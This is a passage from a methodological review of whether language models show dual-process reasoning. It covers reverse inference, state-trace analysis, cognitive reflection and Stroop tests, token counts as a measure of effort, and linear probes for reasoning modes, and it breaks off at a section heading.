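Research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, shows how a test can measure something other than what it was meant to. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review this research in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what they think is inside. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could solve this. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to take account of the change. One explanation is that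 it had memorised the standard puzzle, since published test items probably end up in training data. But other researchers found that many of these errors went away when the text spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag. In those cases, the test had measured whether the model could work out what follows from the bag being transparent.

A model may answer 5 cents on the bat-and-ball problem because the problem appeared many times in its training data, and it may miss an altered version because of a detail that would not confuse a human reader. Neither result would show whether the model uses Type 2 processing.

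Keller and Eisenmann use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material in which the procedure runs. Test scores are mainly evidence of what a system can solve. Dual process theory is a claim about procedure, and very different procedures can earn the same score. This is the main reason to look at activations.

### Reverse inference

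Suppose some feature of a model's activations tends to appear when the model deliberates. A researcher who sees the feature on a new problem might conclude that the model is deliberating. Russell Poldrack criticised this kind of argument in brain imaging in 2006 under the name *reverse inference*. The researcher has evidence about how often the feature appears during deliberation, but the conclusion depends on how likely the model is to be deliberating when the feature appears.

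Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Type 2 | signature) = P(signature | Type 2) × P(Type 2) / P(signature)

If the signature appears in 90 percent of Type 2 cases and 60 percent of other cases, and both kinds of case are equally likely beforehand, then finding it raises the probability of Type 2 only from 50 to 60 percent. Out of 200 cases, 100 are Type 2, and 90 of those show the signature. So do 60 of the other 100, which means that 90 of the 150 cases with the signature are Type 2. The signature is therefore weak evidence of deliberation, even though it appears in most cases of it.

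How much the signature raises the probability of Type 2 depends on the ratio of the two rates, which here is 90 to 60, or 1.5. If only 5 percent of other cases showed the signature, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to about 95 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one case in five is Type 2, the signature with its original rates raises the probability from 20 to just 27 percent.

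Several weak signatures can together provide stronger evidence if they are independent. Three with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 3.4, which turns even odds into a probability of 77 percent. But the usual candidates (long outputs, high uncertainty and particular patterns of activation) may all result from the difficulty of the question, in which case they should count as one signature.

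For language models, the 60 percent figure, the rate at which the signature appears outside Type 2 cases, is hard to estimate. Nobody has a list of which of a model's cases are Type 2, so the researcher estimates the rate from whatever inputs they chose for comparison. If the deliberate set consists of competition mathematics and the comparison set of small talk, the signature will be rare in the comparison set and will look highly diagnostic. It might look much less diagnostic if the comparison set contained questions that are hard but don't require deliberation, such as the date of an obscure treaty. The problem is acute for probes, because a classifier will use any difference between the two sets that helps separate them.

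### When two scores need two causes

An intervention gets around part of the difficulty, because it shows what the model needs a component for. Its results are still easy to misread. Imagine an experiment that measures a model's accuracy on familiar items, which resemble much of its training data, and on novel ones. The experimenter tests the model intact, then with mild damage to some component, then with severe damage. (All of the numbers here are invented.)

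| Condition | Familiar items | Novel items |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Mild damage | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Severe damage | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Mild damage lowers scores by 1 point on familiar items and 35 points on novel ones. This apparent dissociation could arise because the damaged component does the reasoning and another part does the remembering, but a single process can produce it just as well. For example, both scores might depend on the quality of the model's internal signal, which falls from 10 to 6 to 2 across the three conditions. Familiar items are easy, so a quality of 6 is nearly enough for them, but novel items need all 10.

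*State-trace analysis* is a method for detecting this. The experimenter plots one score against the other, with one point for each condition. If a single hidden quantity drives both scores, and increasing it never lowers either score, then all the points must lie on one curve that never falls. The points in the table do, since the novel scores rise from 0.30 to 0.55 to 0.90 when the conditions are ordered by increasing familiar score.

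Two different interventions might leave the model with opposite strengths. After one, it scores 0.60 on familiar items and 0.88 on novel ones, and after the other, it scores 0.94 and 0.55. A general loss of quality cannot account for both results, because the model with the better score on familiar items has the worse score on novel ones, and no rising curve relating the two scores passes through both points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 200 items of each kind, the standard errors would be between 2 and 4 percentage points, while the gaps are 34 points on familiar items and 33 on novel ones.

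Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) explain in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* why the usual statistics miss the problem. Analysis of variance, the standard method, tests whether a manipulation changes one score by more percentage points than another. Treating such a difference as evidence for two processes assumes that equal changes in the hidden quantity produce equal changes in the score, but near a ceiling they can't. State-trace analysis doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the order of the conditions on each score.

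Researchers who work on models face this problem whenever they choose a scale. A fall from 98 to 95 percent looks trivial beside a fall from 70 to 47.5 percent, but both divide the odds of a correct answer by about 2.6. The effect would therefore look selective in percentages but not in log-odds.

### What the method finds in people

The belief-bias experiment that Evans and Stanovich cite is a good test because accuracy and bias moved in opposite directions. Hypothetical acceptance rates show how a single quantity could still explain both changes.

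| Percent who accept the argument | Invalid, unbelievable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Valid, believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 20 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Time pressure | 25 | 40 | 75 | 85 |

Without time pressure, validity raises acceptance by 30 points on average and believability raises it by 40. Under pressure, the effect of validity shrinks to 12.5 points and that of believability grows to 47.5. But the four kinds of argument keep the same order of acceptance, so a single quantity, such as how strong the argument seems, could determine the answers in both conditions. Time pressure would then change only how likely people are to accept an argument of a given strength. When Stephens and colleagues plotted the real data, from a 2005 experiment by Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes, the points for the four kinds of argument fell very close to one rising curve.

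They did the same for 16 datasets from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types. Three datasets included the standard deviations needed for a statistical test, and none of the three required a second hidden quantity. For the rest, they had to assume a standard deviation. With an optimistic 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, six datasets required a second quantity. With 0.20 or 0.30, none did. Experimenters have reported values between 0.15 and 0.25 for similar tasks. The same kind of analysis also removed most of the evidence for two systems in category learning, a separate field.

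Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, had already tested a different source of evidence, the difference between deductive and inductive judgments. People can judge an argument by whether its conclusion necessarily follows (deduction) or by whether the premises make it plausible (induction). Dual process theorists have held that deduction relies more on Type 2 processing and induction more on Type 1. On the single-process view, people use the same assessment of an argument's strength for both judgments, but with different thresholds. If an argument has a strength of 0.6, and people call arguments plausible above 0.5 and valid above 0.8, they will call it plausible but not valid.

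They compared the two views using signed difference analysis, which extends the state-trace method to theories with more than one quantity. One dimension of strength with separate thresholds was enough to explain the data, without a second kind of assessment. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion from three further experiments in *The dimensionality of reasoning*.

A model may reject more invalid arguments under a "careful" prompt than under a "quick" one because it is reasoning better, or only because the prompt raised its threshold for accepting any argument. A test can distinguish these explanations by including valid arguments, which the model would also reject more often if only the threshold had changed.

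These results mean that the dissociations can't be treated as proof of dual process theory, which is a serious problem for the experimental case in people. But they don't refute the theory. Two processes can produce a single curve if the experiment happens to affect both in the same way. Some of the experiments were also too small for the stricter test, and the one by Evans and Curtis-Holmes had only four conditions.

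The method can also suggest a second quantity when one is enough. In a study of category learning, a second quantity seemed necessary until researchers separated the participants who learned well from those who learned badly. One quantity then explained each group. Averaging over language models of different sizes could produce the same error, so each model needs its own plot.

### Double dissociation and its limits

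The results at (0.60, 0.88) and (0.94, 0.55) form a *double dissociation*, in which one intervention harms performance on familiar items and largely spares novel ones, and the other does the reverse. Neuropsychologists value this pattern because it rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder. If novel items were only harder, any damage that hurt performance on familiar items would hurt performance on novel ones too.

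One kind of single-process explanation remains possible, though. Both interventions might change the same quantity, the weight the model gives to stored answers relative to working things out. Shifting that weight one way would make the model worse on familiar items, and shifting it the other way would make it worse on novel ones, while a setting in the middle works well enough for both. Because increasing this quantity raises one score and lowers the other, the points would lie on a falling curve rather than a rising one.

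Applying both interventions at once can distinguish between the two explanations. If they change the same variable in opposite directions, their effects should roughly cancel, and the scores should return to about the intact model's 0.95 and 0.90. If they disable two different parts, the damage should add up, lowering the scores to about 0.60 and 0.55. These predictions are rough, since other components may compensate for the disabled ones, but they are far enough apart to distinguish.

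Even a clean result would show only that two mechanisms are separable, not that they are Type 1 and Type 2. Some brain injuries impair the understanding of speech much more than its production, and others do the opposite, but this doesn't show that listening is intuitive and talking is deliberate. A large model presumably contains many separable mechanisms, such as those for French and for arithmetic. For two mechanisms to count as Type 1 and Type 2, the first would have to be autonomous and the second would have to depend on something like working memory.

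### Six requirements

The full claim, that a language model has Type 1 and Type 2 processing, requires all six of the following. Narrower claims require fewer. For example, the claim that a model's activations carry information about conflict, and nothing more, does not require interventions.

1. **A construct defined apart from the output's label.** Roitman sorts models into System 1 and System 2 by how they produce their output. That is a workable convention for engineers, but no experiment could ever contradict it. The same goes for calling an answer Type 2 because it is long, or correct, or because someone switched on a reasoning mode. A testable definition makes a further prediction. If Type 2 processing needs working memory, then giving the model unrelated material to keep track of should impair it more than it impairs Type 1 processing. If Type 1 processing is autonomous, signs of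 "10 cents" should appear in the activations even when the task is only to count the words in the bat-and-ball problem.

2. **Matched inputs.** The natural comparison for a conflict item is its no-conflict twin. If the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents, and the wording has barely changed. Twins don't match in difficulty, because conflict items are harder almost by definition. The experiment therefore also needs items that are hard for some other reason, such as awkward numbers, and that contain no lure.

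3. **A stated one-process rival.** The researcher should write down before the experiment what a single process would produce. "The task got harder" is one such rival, and a shifted threshold and a dial are others, and they predict different things. Evans and Stanovich's argument from guessing defeats only the version in which difficulty makes people guess. Beating one rival is not enough in any case. Keren, van Rooij and Schul (2007), in *One wrong does not justify another*, made this objection to two psychologists who had argued for dual processes by rejecting a competing theory: both could be wrong.

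4. **Intervention with controls.** Adding any large vector to the residual stream will disturb a model, and so will removing any ten attention heads. The comparison has to be with random vectors of the same length, or with ten other heads from the same layers. It also helps to check that the model still writes fluent text and still answers simple questions, since a model that has stopped understanding the prompt will fail on conflict items too.

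5. **Selective effects in both directions.** One intervention should impair the supposed Type 2 processing and largely spare Type 1, and another should do the reverse. Enough conditions are needed to draw a state-trace plot, at several strengths of each intervention and with both applied at once. Scores should stay clear of the ceiling, where a real impairment can hide. A mechanism that looks untouched at 99 percent accuracy may have lost a good deal.

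6. **Replication across tasks and models, with people on the same items where likeness to people is claimed.** An effect that appears only on bat-and-ball problems may be about bat-and-ball problems. New items guard against memorised answers, and models from different developers guard against the quirks of one training run. If the claim is that models think as people do, people have to take the same test, in the same wording, because published human results come from other items and other instructions. If the claim is only that a model has two kinds of processing, human participants are unnecessary, and the model might turn out to have two kinds that no person has.

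## Behavioural experiments: trick questions, conflict tasks and thinking time

Most studies of fast and slow thinking in language models look only at what the models write. These experiments need few resources and work even on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Their results have changed a lot from one generation of models to the next.

### Reflection tests across model generations

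In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 50 new versions of each of the three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test. They later extended the study to GPT-4. In one version, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, and the lure, or intuitive wrong answer, is 40 cents. Several hundred people answered a sample of the same problems. The study counted lures separately from other wrong answers, because a model can also get a problem wrong by not understanding the question.

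| Percent of answers | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie (small) | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (large) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

The early models rarely gave the lure because they rarely understood the question. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". Almost all of Curie's correct answers were to problems like the one about widgets, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer. Later models that could follow the questions gave the lure more often than people do, but ChatGPT almost never gave it. A low rate of lures is therefore poor evidence of deliberation, because the weakest models have one too.

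The ChatGPT models also wrote out their working in most answers, which davinci-003 never did. To test whether this explained the difference in performance, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to davinci-003's prompts. The model then wrote out steps every time, and its lure answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. But correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, while other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent, so the model replaced the lure with a different mistake more often than with the correct answer. The prompt also named the method to use, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from writing out steps and how much from the hint.

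The reverse test was to tell the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right, and 10 percent of its answers were now lures. The first of the five claims predicts lures when models answer immediately. Lures were common in davinci-003's immediate answers but rare in ChatGPT-4's, so the claim does not describe a fixed property of language models.

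### Correct answers with no working shown

When ChatGPT-4 answers only "20 cents", we can't tell from the output how it got there. It may be using a trained intuition, a habit of subtracting the two prices and halving the result that is triggered by problems worded like this one. Or it may have worked the answer out during the forward pass, perhaps computing the lure first and rejecting it.

Hagendorff and colleagues favour intuition as the explanation because, they argue, a language model has no internal short-term memory in which to re-examine its assumptions. This nearly settles the question by definition. If nothing inside a forward pass can count as deliberation, every answer given without written reasoning is intuitive, whatever the layers did to produce it. The work on parity also showed that a model can be trained to carry out within a forward pass the reasoning steps it previously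 wrote out.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that gave davinci-003 solved problems of the same kind before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget problems from 2 to 92 percent. Seven examples raised it from 12 to 92 percent on the lily-pad problems, and thirty raised it from 0 to about 78 percent on the bat-and-ball problems. The number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the shortcut. The widget problems can be solved by repeating a number, the lily-pad problems by subtracting one from the total time, and the bat-and-ball problems by computing (total price − known price) / 2.

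So a model can learn to avoid lures without writing any steps, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 learned the same way. The experiment also may not be about intuition. Sripada counts picking up a rule from the prompt as slow thinking, so by his definition davinci-003 was using System 2.

Psychologists' deadlines for people don't work on language models, because researchers can't rush a forward pass. Many newer commercial models also write a chain of thought that the user never sees, so researchers can no longer assume from a short reply that the model wrote no steps.

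### Test items in the training data

A model may simply remember the answer to a famous problem. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data *contamination*. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their own items because the three originals and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, and because three items are too few for meaningful statistics.

Changing the objects and numbers prevents a model from relying on a memorised answer, but the model could still use a memorised method. Online explanations of the bat-and-ball problem include how to solve it, and the same formula solves all 50 potato-and-camera problems.

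A no-conflict twin would show whether a model applies the formula out of habit, because halving the difference in that version gives 5 cents when the answer is 10. Solving both versions is better evidence than solving 50 conflict items, though a model trained on enough examples could learn both patterns. Contamination also affects comparisons between models, because the newer model's training data usually includes more text about the test. The sudden improvement with ChatGPT could reflect better reasoning, more exposure to such problems, or both.

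### Chain of thought on counter-intuitive findings

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) deliberately tests models on material they had probably seen. The test uses 40 published findings from economics and social science, and the model has to say what effect a policy had. Some findings are obvious, such as that expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, increases the use of healthcare. Others are counter-intuitive, such as that more parents collected their children late from daycare after the centres began to fine them for it. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, one of which asked them to think step by step.

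He reports the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. The step-by-step prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases, but only by about 4.8 on counter-intuitive ones (17.3 × 0.278, the reported ratio between the two effects). If a model gets a case right half the time without the prompt, the prompt would raise that to about 95 percent for an obvious finding and about 83 percent for a counter-intuitive one.

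Average accuracy rose less than these multipliers suggest, because models differ less on cases that are very easy or very hard for them. When the possible answers were "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", the prompt raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on obvious cases and by 14 points, from 70 to 84 percent, on counter-intuitive ones. He's explanation is that the first step of the chain starts from the intuitive answer and later steps only partly overcome it. He calls this "slow talking" that only sometimes amounts to slow thinking.

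Intuition may not be what separates the two groups of cases. He decided which findings were counter-intuitive, and three other annotators agreed only modestly (a score of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 21 counter-intuitive cases, 13 were yes-or-no questions, while none of the obvious ones were. Models answered 98.7 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, leaving almost no room for a chain of thought to help. The odds ratios include these questions. The percentage-point gains exclude them, but are based on only 8 counter-intuitive and 13 obvious cases.

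A lure should also make a question harder, but these mostly didn't. Across all prompts, models got 69 percent of the counter-intuitive three-way questions right and 68 percent of the obvious ones. A few cases did mislead them badly, including the one on daycare fines, where accuracy was 39 percent even though the original experiment is among the most cited in behavioural economics. But one of the four models, GPT-5.2, got 94.5 percent of the counter-intuitive three-way questions right.

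In He's results, a chain of thought helped on the counter-intuitive cases, but less than it did on the obvious ones. This still counts against the simple expectation that writing out steps removes lures. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) also found that reasoning raised accuracy on ranking problems that contradicted the models' prior knowledge.

### Stroop tests with longer lists

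The Stroop task has a clearer automatic response (reading the word) than a question about policy does. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave models pictures of colour words in lists of varying length.

According to the EurekAlert! press release *AI fails classic attention test*, for the version in the journal PNAS Nexus, GPT-4o named the ink colours of mismatched words with 91 percent accuracy in lists of 5 words, 57 percent in lists of 10 and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to 20 words, then fell to 24 percent at 40. When matching and mismatched words appeared in the same list, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, though none of these models is current.

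The experiment has good controls. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, models remained excellent at naming colours that matched the words and almost perfect at reading the words. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports, citing Patel, that they were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of Xs. So the models could identify the colours and keep their place in a long list. When they failed, they reverted to reading the words instead of naming the colours.

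Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack *executive control*, the ability to keep following an instruction against a stronger habit. But a single process could also explain the results. The model may simply weigh the evidence for each possible word, with the evidence about colour getting weaker as the picture fills up. Weak evidence is enough to name the colour of a row of Xs, because nothing competes with it, but not enough to override a legible word. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the probability the model gives to the correct colour of the Xs falls as the list grows, even while it still names them correctly.

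Patel told Dolan that a model that solves the task by writing code or a chain of thought is avoiding it, much as a person might by blurring their vision. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses a habit. But if a model's Type 2 processing is its chain of thought, a test that forbids a chain of thought can't show that the model lacks Type 2 processing. Patel also expects that more training could teach models to handle longer lists, though he considers that a task-specific skill.

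Text versions of such tests give mixed results. *CogBattery* found much more Stroop interference in models than in people, as described earlier. It also included a go/no-go task, in which participants respond to most items but must withhold the response to a few. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never responded when they should have held back, whereas people did so 21 percent of the time. People make this mistake because pressing a key quickly and repeatedly becomes a habit. The text version involves no key presses or time pressure, so the models may have had no habit to suppress.

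### Larger models and harder conflicts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, are more optimistic about control in transformers. They gave 47 models that accept images 4,410 questions about pictures, many of which contained a misleading cue, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy was 85 percent when the cues agreed and 57 percent when they conflicted. On harder versions with a second, independent conflict, the averages were 63 and 30 percent.

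On the standard versions of the classic tasks, small models did much worse when there was a conflict, while large models did about equally well with and without one. On the harder versions, small models performed at chance with or without a conflict. Large models did better than chance without a conflict and worse than chance with one. A model that can't make sense of the picture should score at chance, so to score below chance it has to process the misleading cue and follow it.

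People show a similar pattern over time when experimenters force them to answer at a set moment. They guess in the first 200 milliseconds, tend to follow the misleading cue by 400 milliseconds, and increasingly answer correctly after that. Wang and colleagues propose that a model's number of parameters plays the role that processing time plays in people.

This is a loose analogy. A person passes through all three stages on a single problem, while each model has one size and gives one answer. Larger models also tend to be trained differently from smaller ones. A curve drawn through 47 models describes how performance improves across them, but it isn't evidence that any one model first favours the word and then corrects itself. Even the largest models did not recover on the hardest conflicts, so the last stage of the human curve is missing there.

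Researchers building older neural network models of the Stroop task added units by hand to strengthen colour naming when the task required it. Wang and colleagues point out that today's models resolve some conflicts without such units. Patel and colleagues attribute the failures on long lists to their absence. Both results are compatible if training gives these models a limited ability to favour the instructed response, enough for one picture with one conflict but not for a list of forty coloured words.

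### Errors that people and models share

On the one-process accounts, both people and models might give content-dependent answers because they match patterns instead of applying rules. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested this with everyday scenarios. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Of the people who answered, 79 percent correctly chose "colder". When the scenario mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent did, presumably because stew makes people think of stoves.

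The study compared 142 people with 46 models. People got 71 percent of the main set of questions right, and Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers were most like theirs, got 61 percent. The questions fell into 22 groups by topic and format, and Gemma mostly did badly on the same groups that people found hard (a correlation of 0.89). When a second set of participants retried the questions they had missed, they often repeated their mistakes, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

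Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced a single head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt. They called a head content-sensitive if the answer changed more when the second prompt had a different object (a mountain instead of a painting), and abstraction-sensitive if it changed more when the second prompt had a different relation (south instead of north). Silencing the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Silencing the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

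Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning in people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. The ablations are evidence for this in models, because they show which components the human-like answers depend on. But silencing the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than silencing other heads, so the answers may have become less human-like partly because the model worked less well. A stricter control would be to silence other heads until accuracy fell by the same amount, then compare how human-like the answers were.

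The evidence about people is less direct, because nobody silenced anything in a person. It rests on people and models making similar errors, which different procedures can also produce. The similarity also weakens as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent, well above people, and their answers were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that someone who gets one of these questions wrong can step back and see the mistake. A dual process theorist would call that Type 2 processing, which these experiments don't test.

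### Token counts and response times

Psychologists infer how demanding a problem is partly from how long people take to solve it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the length of its chain of thought. De Varda and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* and found that people tended to take longer on problems for which a model wrote more tokens. This held for individual problems within a task and for differences between tasks.

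For a given model, the token count is a fair measure of computation, because each token takes one more forward pass. It is less clear that it measures effort. Mental effort in people involves demands on working memory, but a chain of thought can be long because the model restates the question or checks an answer it already has.

In a letter to the journal, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the argument treats a correlation as if it were causal. A simple program that does long multiplication and prints every step could produce a similar correlation. It would print more for 4,738 × 9,265 than for 12 × 11, and people would also take longer over the first. The number of digits explains both, and the program isn't making an effort.

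De Varda and colleagues published replies to this letter and two others, and the replies are cited in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). They maintain that the chains are linked to accuracy and capture important aspects of a problem's complexity, and that a chain can account for how much effort thinking takes people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of using token counts to predict which problems people find slow. But it would hold whether or not the model had a second type of processing, so it isn't evidence for one.

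Some common causes are easy to remove. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models had to infer explanations from what they read. People took longer over longer items, with a correlation of 0.67, so length alone could account for about 45 percent of the variation in their times (0.67² ≈ 0.45). The study therefore used item length to predict both people's times and the models' token counts, then correlated the variation that length did not predict. For GPT-OSS-120B, a clear relationship remained. Reading time therefore doesn't fully explain why people's times and token counts are related, but the number of steps a problem requires still could.

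*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* found that raising the effort setting in two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their token counts matched people. One might expect a change if token count reflected effort. The match seems to depend on which problems need longer reasoning chains, and the setting mostly doesn't affect that. The paper calls token count a coarse proxy for computational cost.

Token counts are even harder to compare across models. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested models of three sizes on questions about images and found that larger models wrote shorter answers at every level of difficulty. Moving up one size often shortened answers by about as many tokens as moving from hard questions to medium ones. A smaller model's longer answers don't necessarily reflect more effort, just as a beginner who writes out every line of a calculation isn't necessarily trying harder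 than an expert who skips a few.

Models also don't always write more when a problem is harder. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research in which models wrote more on the easier problems in a small set of tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* distinguishes recognising that a problem is difficult from deciding how much to deliberate. Someone may see that a problem is hard and give up. Their short response time would then mean low effort on a difficult problem, and a correlation across all problems could hide this.

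The finding most relevant to dual process theory is that reasoning models write more tokens when information goes against common associations, according to evidence cited in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of decisions about what to remove from online platforms. This could happen because a monitor in the model detects conflict and calls for more computation, but it could equally happen because conflict items are harder and models write longer chains of thought for harder items. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with equally hard items that contain no lure. The paper cautions that such correlations do not establish a connection between the procedures people and models use.

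### Models trained to give System 1 or System 2 answers

Researchers can also train models to differ in how they answer. They write two acceptable answers to each question, a quick one based on a rule of thumb (labelled System 1) and a longer one that works through the steps (labelled System 2). They then train one copy of a model to prefer the quick answers and another to prefer the longer ones.

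The two copies will behave differently because the training rewarded them for it. If the "System 2" copy writes longer answers and does better at arithmetic, that is useful for building a product. But the people who wrote the answers chose the labels, and the result would be the same if they had called the two styles "brief" and "thorough". The result is also weak evidence about the original model, which may have had no such division before the training.

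Such a pair of models could still help test the theory if the test measures something the training didn't reward. One option is the working-memory test suggested earlier, which gives the models unrelated material to keep track of. If the labels are right, this material should lower the "System 2" copy's accuracy more, even when both copies start with the same accuracy and write answers of the same length.

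## Classifiers trained to recognise a reasoning mode

A model's answer doesn't show whether it deliberated, so researchers train probes on its activations to recognise which kind of reasoning it is using. These probes often score above 80 percent, and one reached 100. But if each kind of reasoning is paired with a different type of question, a probe can easily score high by recognising the question type instead.

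### How to train and score a probe

Suppose you have 1,000 prompts, half labelled "fast" and half "slow". You run the model on each one and save the residual stream at the last token, at one layer, as a vector h. A linear probe then computes

p(slow) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights w (one for each number in h) and the offset b until p, the probability that the prompt is slow, is high for the slow prompts and low for the fast ones. For example, p is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2. With three or more labels, the probe has a separate set of weights for each and picks the label with the highest score.

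In a model whose vectors have 5,000 numbers, the probe has more weights than there are prompts, so it can fit almost any labelling of the 1,000 prompts, even a random one. It therefore has to be scored on prompts it wasn't trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the prompts into five parts, trains the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. Besides accuracy, many studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen slow prompt above a randomly chosen fast one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

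Even a high score on new prompts doesn't mean that the model uses the information the probe has found. In an extreme example, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B problems that require keeping track of nested brackets (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations with 82 percent accuracy, yet the model got none of the problems right.

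### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed an early safeguard. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. No rule connects the words to these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

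A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to show that fast thinking happens in early layers.

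*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score on random labels measures the probe alone, because activations that encode which word is present make those labels easier to learn. The check is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probes.

Control tasks can't show whether a label coincides with some other feature of the prompts. When it does, the probe decodes real information from the activations and has high selectivity, but that information may not be what the researcher meant to measure.

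### A probe with a perfect score

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, has distinct internal states for deduction (working out what must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Following common practice, they took 250 questions for each type of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each type.

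| Label | Benchmark | Type of question | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic question about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Which hypothesis explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

All 750 questions used the same prompt template, and the probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100 percent at layer 32. A test with 5,000 random shuffles of the labels confirmed that the result was not due to chance.

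The rise from layer to layer may only reflect attention bringing information about the question to the last token. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the earliest layers represent little else there. A probe for the question's topic would probably show the same rise, so the rise does not necessarily show that the model gradually settles into a mode of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to find out what the probe had detected. A probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100 percent, which was inevitable because the deductive questions were exactly the LogiQA questions. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 percent. This is puzzling because two options always mean abduction, so a classifier could get 500 of the 750 questions right by labelling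 the two-option questions "abductive" and all the others "deductive".

In their main test, they removed the effect of format from the activations. They described each question by its benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and fitted a regression to predict the activations h from these features. They then subtracted the prediction ĥ and trained a new probe on the residual r = h − ĥ. The new probe was about 33.5 percent accurate, where chance is 33.3 percent. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

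### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

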